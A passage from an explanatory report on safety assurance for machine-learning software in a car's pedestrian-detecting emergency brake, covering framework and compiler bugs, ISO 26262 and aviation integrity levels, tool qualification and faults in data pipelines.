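Testers therefore often run the same calculation in two ways and look for differences, which is called differential testing. They can use two libraries, two kinds of processor, or the same PyTorch model with and without compilation. To get enough calculations to compare, testers use fuzzing, in which a program generates thousands of small models and inputs. Some generators build models from rules about which operations fit together. Others use a language model to read the compiler's code and write a program that exercises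 a particular part of it.

A difference between two versions doesn't by itself show which one is wrong, or whether either is. Testers allow a small tolerance for rounding, so they miss faults with effects smaller than that. They also miss any fault that both versions share.

Compilers can also cause errors when they reuse earlier results to save time. *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (Ge, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example from PyTorch. A program adds 6 and 3 and correctly gets 9. It then calls a function with the same structure that multiplies them instead. The answer should be 18, but the compiler reuses its work from the addition and returns 9. Each call gives the right answer when tested alone.

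To catch such bugs, Ge and colleagues ran sequences of calls and compared three results for the same call: one without compilation, one from a compiler with nothing stored, and one from a compiler that had handled the earlier calls. If only the last is wrong, the error comes from what the compiler had stored. They tried this on 24 common model types in PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and MindSpore and found 117 bugs, 35 of which depended on earlier calls. They submitted 39 reports, and by October 2026 the developers had confirmed 35 of the bugs and fixed 18.

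Li and colleagues took 77 known silent bugs in PyTorch's compiler and ran five older testing tools on the versions that contained them. A tool got credit for a bug if one of its tests failed before the developers' repair and passed afterwards. Together the tools found 26 of the bugs, and the best two found 12 each. None of the five found any of the 15 bugs in which the compiler had misread the program or wrongly reused an earlier reading. In many other cases, a tool tested the faulty operation but not with the values that trigger the fault. A claim that tests cover every operation in a network is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds.

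Researchers have begun to use AI models to find bugs in this software. Li and colleagues had a language model extract the typical triggers from past bug reports and build them into existing tests, which revealed 23 new silent bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them and marked 14 as high priority. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a description of each known cause of bugs and asked it for short programs that might fail in the same way. They ran these programs with and without compilation in PyTorch 2.10 and found 23 previously unknown bugs, of which developers have confirmed 15.

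Both teams searched only the compiler, and only for bugs similar to ones that people already understood. Auditing a whole library with an AI model would be a much larger job. But GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and a better one would presumably find more bugs.

### From bug counts to safety

These numbers don't by themselves show that machine-learning software is too poor for a car, partly because a bug count depends on how hard people look. Before Ge and colleagues built their tool, they searched the four frameworks' issue trackers for bugs that depend on earlier calls. They found 21 in PyTorch, 4 in JAX, 1 in TensorFlow and none in MindSpore. That doesn't establish that MindSpore is the best of the four, since a framework with fewer users gets fewer reports. Similarly, when AI-written tests exposed 46 previously unknown bugs in PyTorch's compiler, the bug count rose but the compiler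 was no worse than before.

Most of the bugs in these studies have been fixed, because the researchers chose closed bug reports. A fix helps a car only if the car's software includes it. Developers of safety-critical products tend to freeze a library's version once they have tested it, so a product can keep a fault for years after the library's developers have fixed it. Updating the library removes the known faults but may add new ones, so the product's developers then need to review their old test results.

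Research code also differs from product code. Camara and colleagues note that companies often have to rewrite a research model from scratch before they can use it. A rewrite would remove most of the problems Pylint reported, but a team that copies the scripts for preparing data or computing scores also copies their faults. Choosing a popular repository doesn't help, since a repository's number of stars showed no correlation with its number of errors.

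Most bugs can't affect a car's emergency brake, because it runs one network with one input size and a limited set of operations. One bug in Ge and colleagues' collection turned a multiplication into an addition, but only in a program that swaps one function for another between calls. A detector that does the same calculation ten times a second never does this. A more worrying bug in the collection made a compiled PyTorch model keep using its old weights after the program had loaded new ones. If a car's software had this fault and loaded an improved detector without restarting, the old detector would keep running while the car's records showed the new one. To tell these two cases apart, an engineer has to know how the product uses the library, which a count of bugs doesn't show.

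For known bugs, the engineer can do this work one report at a time. Silent faults that nobody has reported are harder because they are missing from every count. A silent fault gets into an issue tracker only if a user notices an odd result, suspects the library and proves the fault is there. Tambon and colleagues observe that users tend to blame their own code first. Yuan and colleagues attribute the large share of crashes in their sample to crashes being easier to detect and report. If a fault in the framework raises the pedestrian detector's miss rate from 5% to 6%, for example, the detector still meets SMIRK's limit of 7%, so its developers have no reason to look for the fault.

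Nobody knows how many such faults remain. If testing tools did as well on unreported faults as the five older tools did on the 77 known ones, they would miss about two for every one they found. Unreported faults may be harder to find, since no user has come across them, or they may occur so rarely in practice that they hardly matter. The faults found in 2026 show that there were still some to find, even in frameworks with millions of users and years of testing. An engineer claiming that the emergency brake's software is adequate can use the issue trackers to rule out particular faults, but needs evidence from the product itself to deal with the rest.

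## What level of rigour do safety standards demand of this software?

Integrity levels come from safety standards. The National Academies' committee divides these into horizontal standards, which cover a technology in every industry, and vertical standards, which cover a single industry. The main horizontal standard for programmable electronics is IEC 61508, and ISO 26262 adapts it for cars. To find out how carefully the emergency brake's inference runtime must be developed, an engineer first considers what could happen to people on the road.

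### From a hazard to a level

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) explains how the rating works. Engineers rate each dangerous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently). Controllability is whether an average driver could still avoid the harm, from C0 (generally yes) to C3 (hardly or not at all).

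The engineers then add the numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum, or a zero anywhere, gives QM, for "quality management", which means that ordinary good engineering is enough. For the two hazards of the emergency brake, the result could look like this:

| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car does not brake for a pedestrian | S3 | E3 | C2 | 8 | ASIL B |
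| The car brakes hard for nothing | S2 | E4 | C3 | 9 | ASIL C |

These ratings are illustrative, and a carmaker would have to justify each one. A pedestrian hit at 70 km/h will probably die, but an attentive driver will usually brake without help. A rear-end collision is easier to survive, but it gets the higher level because there is another car behind on almost every trip and the driver has no time to prevent the braking.

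Changing any rating by one step changes the level by one. If the car had no driver to intervene, the controllability rating for the missed pedestrian would rise from C2 to C3, and the level would rise from ASIL B to ASIL C. For this reason, Schildbach expects high levels throughout automated vehicles.

Each hazard leads to a safety goal, such as "the car does not brake hard without cause", and engineers break the goals down into requirements for hardware and software. A requirement inherits the highest level of the goals it serves, and a piece of software inherits the highest level of the requirements it implements. A wrong result from the inference runtime could cause either hazard, so the runtime inherits ASIL C. The camera driver, the image decoder, the post-processing code and the operating system also inherit ASIL C.

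Engineers can sometimes lower a level by decomposition, which splits a requirement between two sufficiently independent elements that can each meet it alone. In SMIRK's design, the car brakes only if the radar reports an object on a collision course and the network finds a pedestrian. Either one alone can prevent an unnecessary stop, so the engineers could split the ASIL C goal into ASIL B for the radar and ASIL A for the camera and its software.

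The same design has no redundancy against a missed pedestrian, because the car won't brake if either the radar or the network fails to detect the person. The ASIL B goal therefore still applies in full to both, so the runtime drops only from ASIL C to B. If the radar routine and the network run on the same operating system, the operating system stays at ASIL C, since a single fault in it could make both fail.

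To reduce the runtime's level further, the engineers would need a second way to detect people. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) suggests an ordinary program that detects obstacles of any kind, because a car that avoids all obstacles also avoids pedestrians. But such a car would also stop for a cardboard box, which makes the ghost-braking hazard worse.

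If programs with different levels share a computer, developers must apply the highest level to all of them unless they can show freedom from interference. Schildbach lists the usual means: hardware that stops one program from writing into another's memory, a watchdog that checks the order and timing of tasks, and protection for messages between computers. With these in place, a navigation display can stay at QM on the same computer as the pedestrian detector. These measures don't lower the runtime's own level, because a wrong bounding box from the runtime reaches the brakes by the intended path.

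### The levels in four standards

| Standard | Field | Levels, least demanding first | What decides the level | What developers must do at higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Industrial equipment | SIL 1, 2, 3, 4 | How much the safety function has to reduce the risk | Use more of the listed techniques, and stricter ones |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | QM, then ASIL A, B, C, D | Severity, exposure and controllability | Use more of the listed methods, and stricter ones |
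| DO-178C | Aircraft software | E, D, C, B, A | The effect of a failure on the aircraft, from none to catastrophic | Meet more objectives: 0, 26, 62, 69 and 71 |
| IEC 62304 | Medical device software | Class A, B, C | The worst injury the software could contribute to: none, a minor one, or a serious one or death | Class B adds a software architecture and integration tests, and class C a detailed design of each unit |

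Level A is the strictest in aviation, whereas ASIL A and class A are the least strict safety grades in cars and medical devices. The levels also don't convert neatly because they measure different things. IEC 62304 classes depend mainly on how severe the injury could be, while ISO 26262 levels also depend on how often the dangerous situation arises. Software that reads retinal scans would probably be in class C if a patient could lose their sight because of a missed disease, however rare the disease.

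### Activities instead of failure rates

A higher safety level requires more work and more care. Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 software methods in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, including coding rules and ways of checking code, such as walk-throughs and static analysis. The Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) determines how strongly the standard recommends each method.

Three of the methods measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. The simplest counts statements, and the next counts branches, the alternative paths that a program can take. The strictest, MC/DC, requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the code brakes when an object is close and is a pedestrian, they need a test in which only the first condition changes and another in which only the second does.

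None of these levels sets a permitted failure rate for software, so calling the runtime "ASIL C" describes only how its developers worked. For hardware, according to Schildbach, ISO 26262 allows random faults to violate a safety goal at most 10 times in a billion hours for ASIL D, and 100 times for ASIL C or B. For the ghost-braking goal, that is once in 10 million hours. IEC 61508 requires a SIL 4 function that operates continuously to have less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, but engineers calculate this figure from random hardware failures and don't include software faults.

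ISO 26262 makes an exception for software with a long record of use. Developers can skip the prescribed process if they show that incidents have been rare enough. Schildbach gives a limit of 10 incidents in a billion hours for ASIL C.

Software has no wear to measure, and there are other good reasons to grade the development work. Schildbach notes that redundancy offers little protection, because separate teams tend to make the same mistakes when they write the same program. Testers also can't try every input, since even a grey image of 10 by 10 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, can take more values than there are atoms in the visible universe. Schildbach reports wide agreement that the development process matters most for software quality. It is also much easier for an assessor to check whether a code review took place than whether a program fails less than once in 10 million hours.

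Critics of this approach say it never defines "good enough". According to Salay and Czarnecki, ISO 26262 assumes that an "adequate level of rigor" in development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The standard gives no figures for how many faults each method removes or how many will remain. Two teams that apply the same methods can both claim ASIL C for software of very different quality.

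This complicates the safety case for the emergency brake. A test can refute the claim that the network misses no more than 7% of pedestrians. The claim that the runtime meets ASIL C can be refuted by an audit, but not by measuring the runtime's output. The two claims also can't be combined into a single figure for the finished car.

For an airbag controller, the lack of a number matters less than it seems. Salay and Czarnecki note that every failed test is serious at every ASIL, and that developers are expected to fix the errors they find. In effect, the permitted rate of known errors is zero, and a number would apply only to faults that nobody has found. But this only works if everyone can tell what an error is. If the runtime rounds differently from the training framework and a bounding box moves by one pixel, an engineer needs a numerical limit to decide whether the test has failed, and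 the ASIL doesn't supply one.

### What the documents on AI add

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers AI in safety functions across all industries and contains guidance, not requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

The guide sorts AI by how a product uses it and by how well existing standards fit it. The usage levels run from A1, where AI can make decisions within a safety function, to D, where it can't affect safety. Class I technology can follow existing standards, Class II needs additional methods, and Class III has no known adequate methods. The emergency brake is at usage level A1. In a similar example of a car with a camera and a neural network, the guide puts the network in Class II.

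The software beneath the network mostly belongs in Class I. For example, TR 5469 says engineers can review the C++ libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic under IEC 61508, like any other code. It treats the software that translates a model into machine code the same way. Because existing rules already cover the runtime, the novelty of AI doesn't excuse a fault in it.

For cars, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI systems. Its introduction states that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are "not possible" because the uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes quickly. Each project must therefore make its own argument. One clause covers confidence in AI frameworks and development tools.

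*ISO/PAS 8800*, a web page by the tool-qualification company Validas, quotes a typical requirement from the standard: developers must justify that their chosen AI methods can meet the safety requirements. Validas considers this less concrete than older software standards, which name particular test methods and coverage measures. The criticism is fair for the network. For the runtime, however, the more concrete rules remain available, because under ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 26262 may be enough for some of the technology.

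A stricter successor to TR 5469, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is being developed. Its first part will contain requirements, and the others guidance and examples. Work on *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* began in May 2024. The comment period on a committee draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, engineers are to use the requirements together with existing safety standards, so the SILs and ASILs will stay in force.

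### Two attempts to apply the rules

Salay and Czarnecki checked whether each requirement in the software part of ISO 26262 suits a trained model. They found two main obstacles. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, or read a neural network's weights the way a programmer reads code.

They then calculated what share of the standard's methods would still apply under each obstacle, giving highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones. If the model is readable but has no complete specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply. If it has a specification but is unreadable, 97% of the testing methods apply but only 26% of the verification methods. A pedestrian detector is unreadable and also lacks a complete specification.

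For the inference runtime, "multiply these two tables of numbers" is a complete specification, apart from the permitted rounding, and people can read the C++ code that does it. The standard's design rules, such as limiting pointers and avoiding recursion, make sense for the runtime, though they make little sense for a list of weights.

Salay and Czarnecki move some duties from the model to the software beneath it. A model can't handle its own run-time errors, so they expect the platform to handle them and then return the system to a safe state. They don't examine whether existing platforms can do this.

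The other attempt comes from aviation. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) set out to show what developers could do before the dedicated machine-learning standard now known as ED-324 was ready. They chose Level D, the level for software whose failure would have only a minor effect on the aircraft.

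DO-178C normally requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, which is impossible for weights set by training. Dmitriev and colleagues avoid this problem by moving training out of the software process. Engineers train the network while designing the overall system, then give it to the programmers as low-level requirements, meaning instructions detailed enough to turn directly into code. At Level D, the objectives for low-level requirements don't apply, so the traceability problem doesn't arise. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that developers can meet all the remaining objectives.

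This success depends heavily on how little DO-178C requires at Level D. According to their tables, only 9 of its 43 verification objectives apply at that level. At Level C, the objectives for low-level requirements apply again, which brings back the traceability problem. The result does not help with an emergency brake, because a brake failure can kill.

Dmitriev and colleagues also note that tests can reach 100% code coverage and still reveal almost nothing about a network. A network's code mostly repeats the same arithmetic, and they cite an experiment in which one random input ran all of it. Coverage is more informative for a general-purpose runtime, whose code chooses between many operations, number formats and input sizes, although running a piece of code does not guarantee finding its faults.

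In the aviation study, DO-178C applies unchanged to all supporting software, including the operating system, drivers and code written for graphics processors. The matrix library may need its own written requirements. The programmers write the network's arithmetic as ordinary source code, so no general framework has to run on the aircraft.

### What a large GPU framework can and cannot meet

Suppose the carmaker runs the detector in a large framework such as PyTorch, on a graphics processor (GPU), instead of writing its own code. Much of the answer about rigour is in an annex to TR 5469, which assesses whether each software measure in IEC 61508 suits AI technology. The annex rates most of them as suitable for the libraries beneath a model. But "suitable" means only that engineers could apply the measure, not that PyTorch's developers have applied it.

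| What the standards call for | A large GPU framework | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Records of versions and changes | Largely meets it | Open-source developers record every change in public |
| Functional, interface and performance tests | Can meet it | The carmaker can test the finished library itself |
| Static analysis and code coverage | Can meet it for the parts in use | People can read the code, but there is a lot of it |
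| Formal proof of correctness | Only in small parts | The program is too large |
| Guaranteed response times | Hard to show | Many processor cores compete for the same memory |
| Requirements traced to code and tests | Does not meet it | Nobody wrote safety requirements before the code |
| No requests for memory at run time, few pointers | Conflicts with it | GPU programs ordinarily do both |
| Control over suppliers | Does not meet it | The carmaker can't give orders to outside contributors |

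The carmaker's engineers can close some of these gaps later. They can write requirements for the few dozen operations their network uses, trace them to the code and test each one. They can also reserve all the memory when the car starts, if the framework allows it. But they can't go back and make the original programmers follow a safety plan, and much of what an ASIL requires is evidence that the programmers followed one.

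*OSS for Safety Critical Systems* (Ahmann, 2026), a set of slides from the automotive software company ETAS, lists similar difficulties with open-source software in general. A company has less influence over the software's maintainers and can't easily train or direct them. It is also unclear whether a volunteer community can be liable for a fault, although a commercial provider may be.

A carmaker can avoid part of the problem by using the large framework only for training and a smaller runtime in the car. The framework is then subject to the rules for development tools. TR 5469 makes this distinction between TensorFlow, used for training, and TensorRT, Nvidia's software for converting and running models. It describes TensorRT as certified, but gives no standard, level or version for the certificate. Without these, an engineer can't tell whether the certificate covers the operations in the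 pedestrian detector.

Some of the conflicts come from dated rules. TR 5469 notes that IEC 61508's restrictions on creating objects and variables at run time sometimes don't suit modern object-oriented programming. A framework that breaks such a rule may still work correctly. But the rule exists because a program that requests memory while running may not get it, and the engineers would have to show in some other way that this can't happen while the car is approaching a pedestrian.

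### The route for software that already exists

The standards have long had routes for software that was not developed for safety. IEC 61508 has Route 3S, and ISO 26262 has software qualification, which ETAS (2026) describes as suited to less complex software. Operating systems and GPU frameworks are too complex to fit that description.

In January 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8926, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Use of pre-existing software architectural elements*, for complex software that was already available, was not built to order and was not developed under ISO 26262. ETAS expects the document's content to become part of the third edition of ISO 26262.

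Engineers first classify the software by two kinds of uncertainty. It may contain more systematic faults if they know little about how it was developed, and those faults are harder to find if it is complex. *ISO/PAS 8926* (Koravadi, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells documentation software, describes the grades. For development, P1 means there is evidence that the developers followed a recognised standard, P2 means the gaps are believed to be small enough, and P3 covers everything else. For complexity, C1 means measurements show no high complexity, C2 means the complexity is high but acceptable, and C3 covers the rest.

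Software with C1 and either P1 or P2 is in Class I and can go through the ordinary qualification procedure. Class II software needs more work. Koravadi reports that the document advises against using software with both P3 and C3 for safety functions.

A complete PyTorch installation could well end up there, because it is very large and its developers did not follow a safety standard. A small runtime written in plain C by the same kind of volunteers might be P3 and C1. Engineers choose between C2 and C3 by judging whether the complexity is acceptable, and that choice can decide whether a carmaker can sensibly use a library at all. ISO/PAS 8926 doesn't prescribe a general limit on complexity, but companies can set their own, for example on the number of lines of code or possible paths through the program.

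The next step is an impact analysis, which looks at what the software does in this particular product. For the emergency brake, the engineers would list the operations the network uses, the formats of the input images and output boxes, and the memory and processor time the runtime needs. They would also look at functions the car doesn't use, such as the training code, which they can either leave out of the build or show to be harmless. Finally, they must show that unintended behaviour is either absent or poses a sufficiently low risk, and they must again justify what counts as sufficiently low.

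For Class II software, the engineers also evaluate whether it is suitable and verify how they use it. According to Koravadi, this involves more precise safety requirements, a study of the conditions in which the software will run, and additional tests. One requirement might be that the runtime returns all boxes within 50 milliseconds, or reports an error, even while the navigation system is redrawing its map. If the runtime can't guarantee this, the engineers can add a safety mechanism outside it, such as a timer that warns the driver when the boxes are late.

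This route suits a framework better than the ordinary process, because the engineers can supply most of the evidence themselves. The final draft of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2023) requires every claim to refer to the specific version and configuration they intend to use. Even if they only switch on an option that speeds up the runtime's arithmetic, they have to check whether their claims still hold.

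## What must be shown about software used only for data, training and testing?

PyTorch doesn't run in the car if the carmaker uses it only for training, and neither do the labelling tool, the data scripts or the test scripts. Safety standards call such programs tools. A tool doesn't have to be developed to the car's ASIL, but it may need tool qualification, which means showing that engineers can trust the tool for their purpose.

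*A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) explains that engineers can either check a tool's output or qualify the tool. The tool's user is responsible for qualifying it, and the qualification holds for only one application. A supplier can help by providing a kit of requirements, instructions and test reports, but the carmaker still has to show that the kit fits its use of the tool.

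### Two questions about a tool

Car, industrial and aviation standards all build on the same two questions. Could a fault in the tool put an error into the product or hide an existing one? If so, would a later step catch the error?

ISO 26262 rates a tool on its impact and on error detection, according to a summary by the engineering-software company Siemens. Tool impact is TI1 if engineers can argue that the tool can neither introduce an error nor hide one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if they are highly confident that something will prevent or catch a malfunction, TD2 if they are moderately confident, and TD3 in all other cases. The two ratings together determine the tool confidence level (TCL). A tool with TI1 or TD1 gets TCL1, TI2 with TD2 gives TCL2, and TI2 with TD3 gives TCL3.

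According to Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?*, only tools rated TCL2 or TCL3 need formal qualification. ISO 26262 gives four methods for this: a good record of past use, an assessment of how the supplier developed the tool, tests of the tool itself, and development under a safety standard. For a TCL3 tool in an ASIL C project, it recommends the last two more strongly.

IEC 61508 sorts tools only by the damage they could do. A T1 tool, such as a text editor for requirements, contributes nothing to the running program or its data. A T2 tool checks the product and can miss a defect but can't create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that ends up in the product directly or indirectly.

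Aviation has the most detailed scheme, which Pothon (2013) describes in *DO-330/ED-215*. A tool meets criterion 1 if it could put an error into the airborne software. Criterion 3 covers an ordinary checking tool, which can only miss an error. Criterion 2 covers a checking tool whose result developers also use to justify skipping another check. Pothon explains that aviation relies on several filters in a row, and that a criterion 2 tool removes one of them.

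The criterion and the software's level then determine which of five tool qualification levels applies. TQL-1, the strictest, has 76 objectives and TQL-5 has 14, according to *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group for the aviation software standards. TQL-5 does not require knowledge of how the tool was written. A tool needs no qualification if engineers independently verify its output.

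The table applies the three schemes to the pedestrian detector. The aviation column is for a similar, hypothetical detector on a taxiing aircraft, with software at Level B. The ratings are illustrative.

| Tool and its use | Would a later step catch a fault? | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 | DO-330 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling tool, for training images only | Usually, if people labelled the test images separately | TCL1 or 2 | T3 | TQL-2, or none if the test counts as verification |
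| Labelling tool, for training and test images | Hardly ever | TCL3 | T3 | TQL-2 |
| Training framework | Usually, in the test of the finished model | TCL1 or 2 | T3 | TQL-2, or none if the test counts as verification |
| Evaluation script | No | TCL3 | T2 | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if its result replaces another check |

The labelling tool appears twice because each rating applies to one use of a tool. The aviation column goes beyond the existing rules, because training labels are not installed on the aircraft. *Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development* (Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes extending the criteria to tools that manage training data or train models. For cars, Validas reports that ISO/PAS 8800 applies the tool-confidence principles of ISO 26262 to both frameworks and annotation tools.

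The evaluation script gets the highest rating under ISO 26262 because no later check would catch its errors, but only a light one in aviation because it can't change the product. The light rating makes sense for conventional software, where reviews, analyses and other tests would also have to miss a defect. Nobody can review a network's weights, so finding defects depends mostly on the test. If the carmaker also uses the test result to justify not examining the training framework, the script resembles a criterion 2 tool. At TQL-4, the script's developers would have to describe everything it does and verify that it works as described.

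### The argument that testing will catch it

Teams that don't qualify their training framework reason that a sound test of the finished model should expose any bug that makes the detector too poor, so if the detector passes, any bugs in the framework didn't matter.

Aviation accepts this reasoning for compilers. The Forum says that aerospace projects typically do not qualify the compiler because tests of the finished application verify the compiler's output. But engineers derive those tests from written requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Dmitriev and colleagues found that there is no comparable measure of what the tests of a network leave out. A passed test is therefore weaker evidence about a training framework than about a compiler.

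The argument also depends on the test being independent of the software it checks. *Runway Sign Classifier*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, describes a good example, a system that reads airport signs for taxiing aircraft. The team aimed for Level C and used two networks, developed by different people, one trained in MATLAB and the other in PyTorch. They took the images from two flight simulators and kept them in separate repositories so that neither set could leak into the other. A monitor compares the networks' answers and blocks the output if the signs differ or the boxes overlap too little.

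With this design, a bug in PyTorch would affect only one of the networks, and the monitor would have a fair chance of detecting the problem. The study left out the camera and the software that prepares its images, so a fault in either could still cause errors in both networks.

A carmaker can get much of this independence with less work. Two programmers can write evaluation scripts without seeing each other's code and compare the results, and someone can count misses by hand on a small sample. The script described earlier, which skipped images without boxes, left out 100 of 1,000 images. A random sample of 50 would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one of them.

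### Where the argument fails

The argument fails if the same faulty code, such as the scaling routine that cropped every picture, prepares both the training and test images. It also fails if test data leaks into training. The car's camera takes ten pictures a second, and neighbouring pictures are almost identical, so a script that assigns pictures to training or testing at random will put many near-copies in both sets.

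Suppose 40% of the test images have a near-copy in the training data. The detector misses 1% of the pedestrians in those images and 10% of the pedestrians in new images. Its miss rate in the test is 6.4%, which is within SMIRK's 7% limit, but on the road it misses 10%. To prevent this, the script has to put all the images from a drive in either the training set or the test set. Leakage can also happen more slowly, when developers keep choosing the version that does best on the same test images.

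Rare situations are harder to deal with, because even a perfectly independent test gives little evidence about a situation it hardly contains. If the test set has ten images of wheelchair users and the detector finds all ten, the true miss rate for wheelchair users could be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence. To show that it is below 7%, the developers would need 42 separate images with no misses.

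The developers of the runway sign system required images from three airports, in four kinds of weather, at four times of day, and from three ranges each of distance, height and sideways offset, which gives 1,296 combinations. They tagged each image and charted how well the data covered the requirements, which is more than most teams do. But a dataset can meet every one of these requirements and still lack some combinations, such as fog at dusk in San Diego.

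Testing can therefore miss a framework bug that harms only a rare group. For such groups, developers have to find more test images or gather direct evidence about the framework. For example, they can compare single training steps with those of an independent implementation, as Wen and colleagues did at Amazon.

### The development software that carries the most weight

For most projects, the evaluation script and the pipeline that delivers the test data need the strongest evidence, because a fault in either can make a bad detector look good. Any code that training and testing share comes next. The training framework and the labelling of training images need less evidence as long as the test is sound, even though the framework is by far the largest of these programs.

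This order is convenient because an evaluation script may have only a few hundred lines. Its developers can test it on invented detections whose correct score they know. A detector that finds every pedestrian must get a miss rate of 0%, and one that never returns a box must get 100%. The script that skips images without boxes would fail the second check, because it would skip every image and have no misses to count.

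Regulators haven't always followed this order. Dmitriev and colleagues compared their work on runway signs with the 2023 guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator. They found no objective in it that requires correct test procedures for a trained network, and suggested this could be a gap. Existing aviation rules for model-based development contain such an objective, and the team met it by having colleagues review the procedures and results.

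Reviewers can miss numerical mistakes, however. The published paper reports that the overlap between the two networks' boxes has a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54. Overlap lies between 0 and 1, and values in that range with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.47. The mistake may be only in the text, but the team chose the monitor's threshold from this distribution, and a second calculation would have exposed the mistake.

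### Faults in data pipelines

Data pipelines are mostly short scripts that read files, change the data and write it to new files. Their faults tend to be mundane, and most do not cause a crash.

| Fault | How it could happen with the pedestrian detector | A check that can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped records | A script skips files that it can't open, and all the night images are in a newer format | Count the images before and after each step, separately for day and night |
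| Duplicated records | A copying job fails halfway, restarts and writes a batch twice | Compare a digital fingerprint of every file |
| Wrong units | The simulator gives distances in centimetres and the script reads them as metres | Set a plausible range for each value |
| Wrong coordinates | One program gives the corner of a box and the next reads it as the centre | Draw the boxes on a sample of images and look at them |
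| Misaligned labels | One image is missing, so every later image gets its neighbour's boxes | Match images and labels by name instead of by position in a list |
| Stale version | Annotators correct the labels, but training still reads a saved copy of the old ones | Record the version of the data with every training run |

The coordinate mistake moves each box by half its width and half its height. The moved box has an overlap score of only 0.14 with the correct one, and a scoring script typically requires 0.5 for a hit. But if the same conversion prepares the test labels, the detector learns the displaced boxes and scores well. Misaligned labels can be even harder to notice, because boxes from the neighbouring image are only a tenth of a second out of date and look slightly imprecise rather than wrong.

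Real aviation data has had similar faults. The FAA's circular on navigation databases, *AC 20-153* (2005), reports that avionics manufacturers introduced errors when they converted data into its final format. The converted data no longer matched the assumptions built into the equipment.

There are few figures on how often each fault occurs. *Data Pipeline Quality* (Foidl, Golendukhina and colleagues, 2024) examined data problems reported in open-source projects on GitHub. Wrong data types, such as a number stored as text, caused 33% of the problems, and 35% of the problems arose during data cleaning. Most of these projects had nothing to do with cars. Wrong data types are also easy to notice because they often make a program stop, so misaligned labels, which are harder to notice, are probably more common than such counts suggest.

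Schema validation is good at catching wrong types. A schema is a written description of the data, such as "every box has four whole numbers, and none is larger than the image". A program checks each record against it and rejects those that don't fit. It would catch the distances in centimetres, since no pedestrian in a camera image is 3,000 metres away, but it would miss a box that belongs to the previous image, because that box still fits the schema.

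For such faults, developers need lineage, a record of where each dataset came from and which version of which script changed it. Dmitriev and colleagues kept their images on a server and used an open-source tool called DVC, which stores a small text file for each dataset alongside the code. Anyone can then see which images belong to which version of the network. When someone finds a fault, engineers can use the lineage to tell which models and test reports it affects, though lineage doesn't prevent the fault.

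### How strict to be with data

Integrity levels apply to software, but some industries grade data too. Aviation has long graded data such as runway positions, terrain and obstacles, under a standard called DO-200B in the United States and ED-76A in Europe. Users of the standard first write down the quality the data needs, including accuracy, completeness, timeliness and traceability to a source. They then assign a data process assurance level according to what wrong data could do to the aircraft. Level 1 applies if the result could be catastrophic or hazardous, Level 2 if it could be major or minor, and Level 3 if safety isn't affected.

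A higher level requires stronger evidence that nothing corrupted the data on its way to the aircraft. The consultancy AFuzion says that the level also determines how much validation the data needs. The standard also covers the tools that process the data. EUROCONTROL (2018), the European air traffic organisation, replaced parts of its own tool requirements with references to ED-76A. EUROCAE has since published a newer European edition, ED-76B, as *Standards for Processing Aeronautical Data* (2024).

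None of this applies automatically to training images. The FAA's *AC 20-153B* (2016), which explains how to get a data process accepted under DO-200B, excludes configuration files, parameter data and lookup tables that adapt equipment to an aircraft. A network's weights look more like these than like a map of runways. A carmaker could still use the method to set a level for its test labels and then decide how many people must check each one.

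The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* applies across industries and treats data used for machine learning or verification as a possible source of harm. Engineers work through a list of data properties, such as completeness, accuracy and correct sequence, and ask what would happen if each were lost. They combine the severity of the harm with its likelihood to get a data safety assurance level from 0 to 4, which determines the checks the guidance recommends.

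For the pedestrian detector, the Club's method lets engineers justify a higher level for the test data than for the training data, because it considers likelihood as well as severity. A level based only on severity would be the same for both, since a wrong label in either could contribute to a death. But a sound test would probably reveal the effect of many wrong training labels, while nothing in the office would reveal wrong test labels. Engineers have to estimate the likelihood by judgement, though, and a team that trusts its own scripts may well estimate too low.

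### Claims about test data in a notebook

Data scientists rarely use the software in which safety engineers draw up their arguments. They mostly work in notebooks, which are documents that combine text, code and its output. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes pyAC, a tool that puts safety claims directly into such notebooks.

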